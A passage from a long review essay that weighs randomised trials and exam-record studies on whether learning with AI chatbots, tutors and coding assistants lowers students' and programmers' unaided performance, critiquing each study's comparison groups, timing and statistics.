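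Everyone then took a five-question test without AI, with staff in the room. About a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI or notes. On the first test, students who had been given AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher (d = 0.28) than the comparison group, which averaged 56.3%. On the second, they scored 3.9 points higher (d = 0.21) than the comparison group's average of 50.0%. Graders also rated their second essays 0.24 standard deviations higher.

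An ordinary chatbot, with no instructions to withhold answers, improved what students knew when they were tested without it. Only about 70% of those allowed to use AI did so, so the effect on actual users may have been larger.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with Turkey. An explanation of how CRISPR works contains the facts needed for a test on CRISPR, whereas the answer "2x − 3y + 13 = 0" doesn't show how to find a parallel line. The Middlebury students also used ChatGPT differently. More of them asked it to explain concepts (56%) than to draft text (29%), and they shifted some of their time from writing to reading and searching.

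Contractor and Reyes describe the risk with a simple model in which a student divides effort between research and writing, and both produce knowledge. AI can make research more productive by explaining things. It can also write the essay, which gives the student less reason to read or think because their own effort no longer improves it. On average, the benefit to research outweighed the loss of effort. Students who left the writing to ChatGPT handed in highly rated essays but had no advantage in the unaided essay a week later, as the model predicts. However, they were only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, and they had chosen to work that way.

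Barcaui's students also used ordinary ChatGPT on unfamiliar technical topics, but they did worse on the later test than students who had studied without it. Study time is a likely reason the result differs from Middlebury's. The longer delay before the test could be another, since the advantage at Middlebury had already shrunk after one week and might not have lasted six.

### Tutors compared with classes, or with nothing

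Some of the most encouraging results come from trials that compared AI tutoring with something quite different from practising alone, such as a class. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a trial by Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, and colleagues. Fewer than 200 students in an introductory course learned one topic in class and another from an AI tutor in their dorm rooms, in random order. Because every student did both, differences in ability between students largely cancel out. Students took a brief test before and after each lesson, and learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time.

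Kestin had given the tutor correct solutions and told it to keep replies short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try first. Students probably took the tests after the dorm sessions without AI, since the sessions were supervised over Zoom, but KQED does not state this outright. The tests came straight after the lesson, so they measured immediate gains.

The trial compared AI tutoring with "active learning" classes, in which students work on problems together and the lecturer gives feedback. Beating these classes is impressive because they are a demanding standard. But only the tutored students could work at their own pace, which might account for part of the gain. The trial can help a physics department decide how to introduce a topic. However, no group worked through the same problems in their rooms without the AI, so the trial can't show whether students who use AI for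 practice would have learned more by practising without it.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank test of an after-school programme in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. First-year senior secondary pupils, typically 15 years old, could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, to improve their English. Teachers introduced each topic with a prepared prompt that set the AI up as a tutor, then walked around keeping pupils on task.

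Pupils took the final test on paper, with monitors in the schools, so they worked without AI. Those who had won a place in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those who had lost the draw. That result includes questions about AI and digital skills, which the sessions were almost certain to teach. On English alone, the gain was 0.24. The ordinary end-of-year English exam may be more informative, since the schools ran it themselves and it covered the whole year's material. The gain on that exam was 0.21.

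Pupils who lost the draw attended only their normal classes. Those in the programme got AI along with up to 18 hours of additional English, a teacher's supervision, a partner and time at a computer, any of which might have raised scores. De Simone and colleagues put the benefit at 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, but the same extra hours of English without AI might have helped too.

Many pupils also missed the final test (36% of those with a place and 50% of those without). De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about who was missing, and it stayed positive. The effect depends heavily on one school, Idia College, which supplied a third of the pupils with a place. Without that school, the overall effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16.

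*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the newer trials, has a similar comparison group. It recruited 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23, through the careers platform Handshake, whose AI division ran the study. Participants took a test modelled on the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate school. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching educational videos on unrelated subjects, before taking a second test with new questions.

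Participants took both tests without AI, and Northcutt and colleagues discarded sessions in which people kept switching browser tabs. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2), or up to two extra correct answers out of 27. That average covers 13 AI tutors, some small and cheap, and all had only brief instructions. Their pupils gained about as much as pupils of human tutors, who gained 0.6 points more. This comparison is less certain because there were far fewer sessions with human tutors, and Northcutt and colleagues could not establish that AI and human tutoring were equivalent on the verbal questions alone.

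An hour of tutoring on mistakes from a practice test should beat an hour of unrelated videos. Northcutt and colleagues did not include a group that spent the hour working alone from a book of GRE problems, so their study cannot show whether tutoring beats unassisted practice.

### Averages that mix assisted and unaided scores

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can show whether AI helps or harms unaided performance on average only if it separates tests that students took with AI from tests they took without it. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base raised scores by 48% when students were using it and lowered them by 17% on the exam they took without it, so an average of the two would not show the effect on either.

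When students hand in essays or projects, it is easy to mistake AI-assisted performance for learning. At Middlebury, graders rated the first essay 0.34 standard deviations higher for students with AI access. A meta-analysis might well record this as a learning outcome, although ChatGPT had written some of the text. When the students wrote an essay without AI a week later, the difference was smaller, at 0.24 standard deviations.

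*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports no significant difference in results by discipline, measurement tool, length of the intervention, type of task, AI platform or model version. None of these features is whether students had AI during the final assessment, so the lack of a difference between measurement tools doesn't show that students do equally well without AI. Individual trials with a supervised final test are better evidence on that question than a pooled average.

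### Which designs help and which harm

On a common scale, the differences in unaided scores look like this:

| Trial | What the comparison group did | When the test came | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Same problems, with notes and textbook | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Same problems, with notes and textbook | Same session | −0.01 |
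| Barcaui | Same kind of talk, with more hours of study | 45 days later | −0.68 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Same reading and essay, in the same time | Same session; a week later | +0.28; +0.21 |
| De Simone and colleagues, English only | Normal classes, no extra sessions | End of the programme | +0.24 |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Unrelated videos | Same session | about +0.38 |

(The last figure uses the spread of people's gains rather than of their scores, so it is only roughly comparable.)

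The results from Nigeria and the GRE study show that an AI tutor is better than no tutor, which matters a great deal where teachers are scarce. They are little help in judging whether students learn less when they use AI for work they would otherwise have done themselves. The Turkish and Middlebury trials are the most useful for that question because their comparison groups did the same work in the same time, but the two trials found opposite effects.

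The most plausible reason is that students used the chatbot for different things. At Middlebury, they mainly used it to explain new material that they had to know for the test. In Turkey, pupils mainly used it to get answers to exercises set only for practice, so they could earn the marks without doing the thinking the exercises were meant to provoke. Students in the GRE study had no assignment to hand in, so the AI could not complete one for them.

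This explanation fits the trials, but none of them tested it. The trials also differ in subject, student age, country and length, and any of these could have affected the results. A direct test would give the same students both kinds of task, with the same chatbot, and compare their unaided scores.

The GPT Tutor results suggest that withholding answers is a sensible precaution in practice exercises, but the form that Bastani and colleagues tried did not improve exam results. In the word-puzzle experiment by Kumar and colleagues, coaching led to worse results than giving answers. The tutors that did raise scores also explained ideas, chose problems to suit the student's mistakes, or came with extra lessons, so hints were at most one part of the help students received.

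Study time is the other factor that schools can control. Students who finish early with AI and stop there may learn less, even from a tool that teaches well. Barcaui's students stopped early. The Middlebury students had 35 minutes with or without AI, and those who used it spent some of the time they saved on writing to read more.

All of these trials measure failure to learn rather than loss of existing skill. Contractor and Reyes picked topics that most students knew little about, and Barcaui excluded anyone with formal training in AI, so those students had hardly any skill to lose. The Turkish pupils had met each topic before, but they took no test before practising, so the trial can't show whether GPT Base users ended up below where they started. Hamsa Bastani also described the worry as a failure to learn, telling Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI as a crutch may never build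 the basic skills they need to use it well.

The pupils in the Turkish trial who practised without AI couldn't do the mathematics alone either, averaging 32% in the exam. Practising with GPT Base lowered scores by five points, but for backup capability that matters less than how far all three groups were from mastering the problems.

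## Programmers tested after using a coding assistant

Programmers keep learning throughout their careers because the libraries they use (collections of ready-made code) change. With an AI assistant, they can finish a job in an unfamiliar library without learning how it works. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how much people understand after working this way. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, supported the work and published its own summary.

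### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people through an online work platform and paid each $150. All had used Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio, a Python library. Anthropic calls them mostly junior engineers, although more than half said they had been coding for at least seven years.

Participants did a short warm-up exercise alone, then had up to 35 minutes for two tasks in Trio. They had to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run, and then write code that looks up records and handles missing ones. Half the participants had a chat assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write a complete solution on request. The rest had no AI. Both groups had written instructions and web search. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

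Trio is for programs that spend much of their time waiting, such as for replies from a website. An ordinary program sends one request, waits for the reply, then sends the next. With Trio, a program can send many requests and do other work while it waits for the replies. The programmer writes "async" functions and uses the word `await` to mark the points where they may pause. Calling an async function only creates an object called a coroutine, which doesn't run until the program awaits it. To run several functions at once, the programmer opens a "nursery", a block of code that starts them all and doesn't end until every one has finished. A learner also needs to know what happens to the others when one function fails, and how to collect results, because the command that starts a function in a nursery returns nothing.

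Someone can know Python well and still get this wrong. A debugging question gives people some faulty code and asks what the fault is. Here is a made-up example:

```python
async def fetch(user_id):
    await trio.sleep(1)
    print("Found user", user_id)

async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        nursery.start_soon(fetch(1))
        nursery.start_soon(fetch(2))
```

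This program should look up two users at the same time, but an error in the last two lines stops it. `fetch(1)` calls the function and passes the resulting coroutine to the nursery, which needs the function and its input separately, as in `nursery.start_soon(fetch, 1)`. Some participants, mostly in the group without AI, made this type of error during the tasks.

### A gap of 17 points, not 17%

Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67% (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the 67% score. Many accounts instead describe the AI group's score as "17% lower", including InfoQ's news report *Anthropic Study* and *Agents That Teach* (2026), a paper on what programmers learn when they work with AI.

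The 17-point figure may be slightly too high. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is 15 percentage points. Anthropic's chart puts the group without AI at about 65%, so the relative drop is still close to a quarter. With only 26 people in each group, the 95% interval for the effect size d runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

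The groups were not perfectly matched at the start. Six people in the group without AI got full marks on a five-question check of async concepts, compared with three in the AI group. A difference of three people can't explain most of a gap this size, and adjusting for warm-up speed barely changed the gap.

The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance, but they offer a plausible explanation. The typical AI user ran into one error during the tasks, while the typical person without AI ran into three and had to fix them alone. Many of those errors involved concepts covered in the quiz.

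The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI had clearly saved time, but several people without it had been stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study, which may be why most of the saving disappeared. Some AI users also spent a long time on their questions to the assistant, up to 11 minutes in total. All the AI users finished the second task, but four people in the other group ran out of time. The group without AI scored higher on the quiz despite completing less of the work.

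On the first platform that Shen and Tamkin tried in their pilots, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions reduced this only to 25%, and some people also used AI on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. An online study that doesn't check whether people follow the rules may have many AI users in its "never-assisted" group, and its final scores may not measure unaided performance.

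### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns, which cover 24 of the 26 people.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
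| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 33%, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged 69%, about the same as people who had no AI. These averages don't establish that AI does no harm as long as people ask it to explain things.

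The table can't support that conclusion because people chose how to use the assistant, as in the fraction experiments. Someone who already understood async programming from another library could ask good questions about concepts and fix errors alone.

The groups are also tiny, and individual scores varied so much that an average of four people could easily be off by 20 percentage points, and an average of two by nearly 30. Shen and Tamkin used the quiz scores themselves to divide the patterns into high-scoring and low-scoring ones, so the two sets were bound to look different. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish a causal link.

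Nine people pasted the assistant's code and nine typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the two groups had similar quiz scores. This suggests that retyping code may not teach people much, contrary to common advice, but the evidence is weak because participants chose their own method.

InfoQ presents an older study as independent confirmation of the patterns. Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Programming Education*, followed 32 second-year students at the University of Maribor in Slovenia for ten weeks as they learned React, a library for building interactive web pages. For the first nine weeks, the students could use any AI on their assignments. In the tenth, they had two hours to build an application for tracking television shows while two teaching assistants watched. They could use Google and the official documentation, but no AI.

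Students who said they had used AI more for generating code or for debugging tended to get lower grades on this final assignment (correlations of −0.31 and −0.36, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The correlation for using AI to get explanations was −0.20, which was not statistically significant. With only 32 students, the difference between −0.20 and −0.31 is too small to be weighed heavily, so this is weak evidence that explanations are safer. Jošt and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only a negative relationship as evidence. The result for generating code would not be significant under the usual two-sided test either.

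Weaker students may also have needed more help, and Jošt and colleagues suggest that future research check whether students with lower earlier grades used AI more. No group learned React without AI. The final assignment still resembles real work more than a quiz does, because students had to build something that ran.

### Timing, motivation and what the quiz left out

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that the result may not predict long-term skill. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which computer science students in Sydney did three short tasks in the language C, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The 55 students in the analysis then answered ten open questions about the tasks from memory, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

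ChatGPT users wrote better code than the web-search group, scoring 89% against 69%, but remembered less of it. They scored 41% against 53% on the first set of answers, and 39% against 52% two days later. The gap barely changed, which does not support Barcaui's suggestion that ChatGPT users forget faster.

This addresses the worry about timing only for memory, and only over two days. Many of the questions were about details of the code each student handed in, and people remember less about code they didn't write. A student could forget how a function handled empty input and still be able to write a new one. Bergh and colleagues also told the students about the second test in advance, so some may have reviewed the material in between.

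The writer Tom Smykowski objected, InfoQ reports, that the Trio experiment measures how AI affects learning new things, not programmers' existing skills. He is correct, and learning is what Shen and Tamkin set out to measure. The lower scores reflect a failure to learn Trio rather than deskilling, because nobody knew it beforehand. However, AI users scored lower on average at every level of coding experience, including among people with seven or more years.

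The participants also had little reason to study, although they knew a quiz was coming. They got a flat fee, were told to work as fast as possible, and would probably never need Trio again. Both groups had the same weak incentive, so it can't explain the gap by itself, but it may well have made the gap larger. AI lets a person in a hurry finish the task without working out how Trio behaves, which they would otherwise have to do. One AI user said afterwards that they had become lazy and had read the introduction less closely than they otherwise would have. Another said the time limit made them skip the thinking they would normally do.

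Shen and Tamkin accept that people learning a library for their own job would have more reason to learn it, but add that deadlines put junior developers under similar pressure at work. I think both points are fair, and they suggest that the loss depends partly on how much time an employer allows for learning.

The quiz also had no questions that required writing code, a limitation that matters more for backup capability. Shen and Tamkin left such questions out to avoid penalising syntax errors that a web search can fix. They mainly wanted to know whether people could check code written by AI, and reading and debugging are the right skills to test for that. Without the assistant, however, a programmer would have to write a working Trio program, and we don't know how many people in either group could have done so.

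### Beginners who used AI and learned as much

An earlier experiment with children included that missing test and found no clear loss. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 in ten online sessions over three weeks. About half could use Codex, an early OpenAI system that turned plain descriptions into code. During the lessons, the Codex group scored 80% on code-writing tasks, and the others scored 44%.

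The day after the lessons ended, everyone wrote programs without Codex or the documentation. The Codex group scored 61% and the comparison group 63%. On new tasks a week later, the Codex group scored 59% and the comparison group 50%. The 9-point difference could be due to chance, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.8 standard deviations, so a large loss from using Codex is unlikely.

When the children used Codex, they handed in its code unchanged about half the time. But after every program they wrote, they had to modify a working version by hand, without AI, so a child who had copied a loop from Codex had to work out what it did. Kazemitabaar and colleagues say that learners may have picked up Python from these exercises. Pupils in the Turkish mathematics trial, who did worse after practising with a plain chatbot, had no such exercise between copying an answer and sitting the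 exam. It would be easy to test whether the exercises make the difference by leaving them out for half the class.

The benefits may also depend on what people already know. Children who had scored well on an earlier test in Scratch, a simpler visual programming language, averaged 86% on the later writing tasks if they had used Codex and 63% if they hadn't. Among children with low Scratch scores, Codex made almost no difference. These subgroups had only 16 to 18 children each, so the result needs replicating.

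Two other studies often appear alongside this one, but their comparisons are less useful. Gardella and colleagues compared people who programmed with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, with people who had a human partner. *Clearing the Fog of War* (2026) reports that the Copilot users did better while using it, but that the two groups did not differ significantly when they worked individually a week later. Because everyone started with either Copilot or a human partner, the result doesn't show whether either group would have learned more alone.

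In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested LeetCoach, a chat assistant that gives hints and refuses to write solutions. Nineteen students solved one programming problem alone, one with LeetCoach and one alone again, with about ten minutes for each. The nine novices did much better on the last problem than on the first and nearly caught up with the ten advanced students.

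No control group did the same three problems without LeetCoach, so practice or an easier final problem could explain the improvement. Tran-Le and colleagues did not have experts check that the problems were equally hard, and the gains were not statistically significant. The platform also has a button that uses AI to turn a rough outline into working Python. The researchers describe only the chat as limited to the middle problem, so some AI help may have been available on the other two. They call the work exploratory, but it does show that novices will tolerate an assistant that withholds answers.

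### From chat assistants to coding agents

Most of these experiments tested AI that people consult while they program. Many programmers now use coding agents, which take an instruction, edit the files, run the program and correct their own errors. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that the leading systems solved 2% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified in October 2023 and 78% in April 2026.

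Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a greater loss than the one they measured. They think their comparison group learned to debug from errors, and someone who uses an agent may never see the errors or write the code. *Agents That Teach* similarly argues that programmers used to learn in passing as they searched for a fix, read explanations and weighed the alternatives, and that an agent makes these steps unnecessary. The prediction is reasonable, and the four people who let the chat assistant write everything did score poorly, but they are too few to confirm it.

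A search found no 2026 studies that took AI away from experienced programmers and compared their skill with their own earlier skill or with that of a group that never had AI assistance. It also found none that completely removed AI from people who had been working with agents. Long-term evidence is scarce even for students. *It's Complicated* (2026), a study of AI feedback in a programming course, cites a review in which most projects lasted one semester.

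The closest test of an agent is *(Im)Paired Programming* by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), who asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with a larger board. Half had an agent that edited their files, and half had a deliberately limited chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines. The agent users produced more complete games in less time, but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked (d above 0.80).

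Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the limited chatbot. The former agent users did no worse, and if anything slightly better, because they started with better code. Balepur and colleagues report that this advantage reverses when they adjust for how complete each game was at that point. But the agent had made those games more complete, so the adjustment removes part of its effect. A programmer who loses access to the agent still has the code it wrote. Good code seems to have made up for poor understanding in a small game, but I doubt it would in a large system, where finding the right place to make a change can be most of the work.

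No group in the experiment went entirely without AI assistance. Balepur and colleagues kept the limited chatbot because they thought a complete ban would be hard to enforce. The cheating in the Trio pilots supports that concern.

Experienced programmers are also hard to study, because many now refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 57 open-source developers to record how long their own tasks took. It randomly allowed AI on some tasks and banned it on others. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was banned. Another developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

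These developers had a median of ten years' experience, and their reluctance to work without AI is not evidence that they had lost skill. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people dislike slow methods even when they are able to use them. The experiment compared speed with and without AI, which measures how much the AI adds, not loss of skill. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) followed 95 professional engineers for six months, but it used questionnaires about how they saw their work and did not test what they could do without AI.

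Programming contests are real tests that skilled people take without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so Yao looked for habits that AI would probably produce, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Those habits could also come from skill or patience.

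Among Codeforces users who didn't appear in the records of two elite contests, those with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly. A difference of one standard deviation in those signs corresponded to a rating gain that was lower by about 6% of the average gain. Codeforces doesn't supervise its contests, so AI may have affected the ratings too. The International Collegiate Programming Contest bans AI and supervises entrants in person. Among its entrants who had joined Codeforces in the AI era, those whose habits had shifted further towards the AI pattern were on teams that scored somewhat higher (p = 0.055).

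Yao suggests the contest's qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, let through people who use AI to practise harder and stop those who use it in place of practice. That would fit both results. It also means the contest can't show how often AI use holds people back, because anyone seriously harmed by using AI would probably have failed to qualify.

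## Exam records as students took up AI

School exams already serve as large-scale withdrawal tests. Students do their homework for months with whatever help they can find, then sit a supervised exam without it. Schools keep the results, so researchers can follow far more people for far longer than in an experiment, but nobody assigned AI use at random.

The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes how grades fell in a Brown University class when AI was taken away. A drop like this doesn't by itself show that students learned less. Researchers also need each student's earlier exam results and the results of similar students who didn't use AI.

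### Thirty months of exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in central China, covering up to 30 months from September 2022. The students sat closed-book exams every month in seven to nine subjects. They also received and submitted weekly homework through an online platform, which recorded their scores and how long they took.

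The data on AI use come from a June 2025 survey that asked students when they had first used generative AI. Teachers told them to check their account registration dates before answering. About 80% had started by then, mostly with Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Adoption in this study means only that a student had started using AI, not that they used it for a particular assignment.

Strömberg and colleagues rescaled all scores so that students who had not started using AI averaged 100. A 20% loss means 20 points on this scale, not 20% of a student's own earlier score.

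Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 points higher than they would otherwise have been, and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Their monthly exam scores were 20 points lower. The exam loss grew for about six months, then levelled off, and averaged 13 points over all the months since students started.

The county's students also take two high-stakes exams, the Zhongkao for entry to high school and the Gaokao for entry to university. AI users scored about 7 points lower on each. The widely quoted losses of 24% on the Zhongkao and 18% on the Gaokao apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier.

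| Group | Change in monthly exam score after 6–10 months |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | −27 |
| Science and mathematics | −22 |
| English | −17 |
| Chinese | −9 |
| Lower secondary students | −24 |
| Upper secondary students | −17 |
| Boys | −22 |
| Girls | −18 |
| Top third in September 2022 | −24 |
| Bottom third in September 2022 | −16 |
| Use AI five hours a week or more | −30 |
| Use AI up to one hour a week | −5 |

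Boys reported using AI for more hours, which accounts for most of the difference between boys and girls. Part of the gap between strong and weak students comes from measuring their falls in points rather than percentages. A strong student's fall of 24 points from 111 is 22% of that student's score, while a weak student's fall of 16 points from 88 is 18%.

Homework times suggest that the losses came from using AI to finish assignments quickly. Of the students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished assignments in under 50 minutes on average, faster than almost anyone who didn't use it. These students got high marks for homework but low marks in exams. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. Strömberg and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the faster students would have avoided the losses by spending longer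 on homework, because students chose how long to spend.

Strömberg and colleagues inferred from homework times of under 45 minutes that about half of the students who had used AI for more than five months had handed their homework over to it completely. An essay about the study, *The 50 Percent Problem*, wrongly applies that figure to all students.

### How staggered difference-in-differences works

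Exam scores rise and fall for many reasons, such as a hard paper in March. *Difference-in-differences* removes changes that affect everyone by subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that started using AI. The design is *staggered* when people start at different times. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 students who start using AI in month 7 | 102 | 85 | 81 |
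| 300 students who start using AI in month 13 | 99 | 101 | 83 |
| Students who never use AI | 100 | 103 | 101 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. For the early starters, take the change from just before they started to month 12: 85 − 102 = −17. The never-users gained 3 points over the same months, so the estimated effect is −17 − 3 = −20.
2. For the late starters, do the same from month 12 to month 18: 83 − 101 = −18. The never-users lost 2 points, so the estimate is −18 − (−2) = −16.
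3. Average the two, counting each student equally: (100 × −20 + 300 × −16) / 400 = −17.

Only changes in scores matter, so the groups can start at different levels, but the comparison group must be free of AI's effects. Some older methods would also compare the late starters with the early starters, who were already using AI. Because the early starters lost another 4 points between months 12 and 18, that comparison would put the late starters' loss at only 14 points. Strömberg and colleagues avoid this by using students who had not started by June 2025 as their main comparison group.

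### Were the students already slipping?

The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without AI, the scores of students who started using it would have changed by the same amount as those of never-users. If the late starters in the example were losing interest in school and would have dropped 10 points more than the never-users even without AI, then AI would have caused only 6 of the 16 points.

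Strömberg and colleagues found no sign of a long decline in scores before students started using AI. In the ten months beforehand, students who later used AI and students who never did had almost identical average scores, which rose and fell together. But this comparison would miss anything else that happened in the same month a student started. Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, gives the example of parents leaving to work elsewhere, which might both lower a child's marks and push the child towards AI. A first smartphone could have a similar effect, since it brings games and videos as well as chatbots.

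Strömberg and colleagues reply that students who don't use AI almost never fall more than 20 points over six months. They found only five who did. This argument is strongest for 2022 and 2023, when few students used AI, so most students whose parents left or who got a phone would still have been non-users. Such events are therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, though they could have added to it.

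Students who start using AI later may be a better comparison group than students who never start, because they are probably more like the early users. When Strömberg and colleagues added them to the comparison group, the estimated loss was again 20 points. But the published estimates and standard errors for exam scores, homework scores and homework times all match those from the original analysis to two decimal places. Adding thousands of students should have changed at least some of these figures slightly, so the software may not have actually added them.

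The starting dates are a bigger problem. Some of the largest losses, about 25 points after five months, are for students who said they started using AI in September or October 2022, before the release of either ChatGPT (November 2022) or Doubao (August 2023). It is hard to see how these students could have given AI enough of their homework by early 2023 to lose 25 points. If they started later than they said, they should have lost little or nothing by then.

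The largest entrance-exam losses are in doubt because everyone with two years of AI use by June 2025 had started before Doubao existed. Strömberg and colleagues could not check earlier trends for these exams, since students sit each one only once. The claim that the full loss takes two years to appear comes from comparing different students who had used AI for shorter and longer periods.

The spread of the scores is also puzzling. The standard deviation is between 21 and 43 points in single subjects, but only about 15 for the average across a student's subjects. Averages would vary this little only if a student's marks in different subjects were almost unrelated, with a typical correlation below 0.2, but in most schools students who are good at physics tend to be good at mathematics as well.

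Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, adds that the paper by Strömberg and colleagues gives little insight into the quality of the exams. The students' own teachers wrote and marked the monthly exams. Strömberg and colleagues partly address this with county-wide exams, on which students at different schools answered the same questions. The loss on those exams was 23 points.

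The loss may still be real. Its relation to hours of use is what one would expect if AI caused it, although students who were losing interest in school might also have used AI more. But the size of the loss is too uncertain to rely on until other researchers have examined the data.

### Word problems and graphing problems

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, compared two kinds of question instead of two groups of students. They used American placement test records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. More than 400 colleges use the test to decide which mathematics course a new student can take. Students typically take it once without supervision, practise on the platform and then take it again, either at a supervised centre or at home.

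A student can copy a word problem into a chatbot and paste back the answer within seconds. Graphing problems were much harder to hand over to a chatbot because students had to read a plot on the screen and manipulate it with the tools in ALEKS. FutureEd points out that a student could upload a screenshot to a chatbot but would still have to recreate the graph in ALEKS. If students used AI to avoid practice, they should have lost more practice on word problems than on graphing ones.

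This makes graphing problems a control, since weaker incoming students, pandemic school closures or a general drop in effort should lower scores on both kinds of question. Rismanchian and colleagues measured how results on word problems changed relative to graphing problems after ChatGPT's release. They included only test questions that the software had assigned at random, because it chose the others based on how well each student was doing.

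On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graphing problems over eleven quarters (odds ratio 0.75, 95% interval 0.56 to 0.98). Results on graphing problems stayed roughly level. A 25% fall in odds would lower a student's chance of a correct answer from 80% to 75%. FutureEd reports a drop from about 80% to 60% and equates it with the 25% fall in odds, but a drop that large would cut the odds by more than 60%.

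On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% relative to graphing problems. Students also answered word problems faster on these tests, but not on supervised ones. During ordinary practice, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graphing problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. Fifth-graders, who probably have less freedom to use AI, showed no detectable change.

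The evidence for a loss on supervised tests is statistically fairly weak. It comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions. Rismanchian and colleagues shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graphing problem" among the questions a thousand times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. It did so in 5.6% of the shuffles, or 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty.

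The fall on supervised tests and the rise on unsupervised ones could have separate causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain both. The rise is good evidence that students used AI during unsupervised tests. The fall could be partly due to a decline in reading, which would hurt students more on word problems than on graphing problems.

The drop in practice time makes AI the more likely explanation, but that drop was measured in a different set of students. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI, so they can't show that the students who relied on it were the ones who later did badly. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

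Graphing problems will be less useful as a control in future studies. AI agents that operate a web browser can increasingly manipulate on-screen graphs, so students may soon hand over both kinds of problem to AI equally easily.

### A much smaller difference at an Israeli university

Many universities have course grades from before and after ChatGPT, but most grades include work that students could have done with AI. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied grades at a large Texas university. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades, and the effect points to outsourced work* reports that the share of A grades there rose by 13 percentage points in courses heavy on writing and coding, mainly because of homework.

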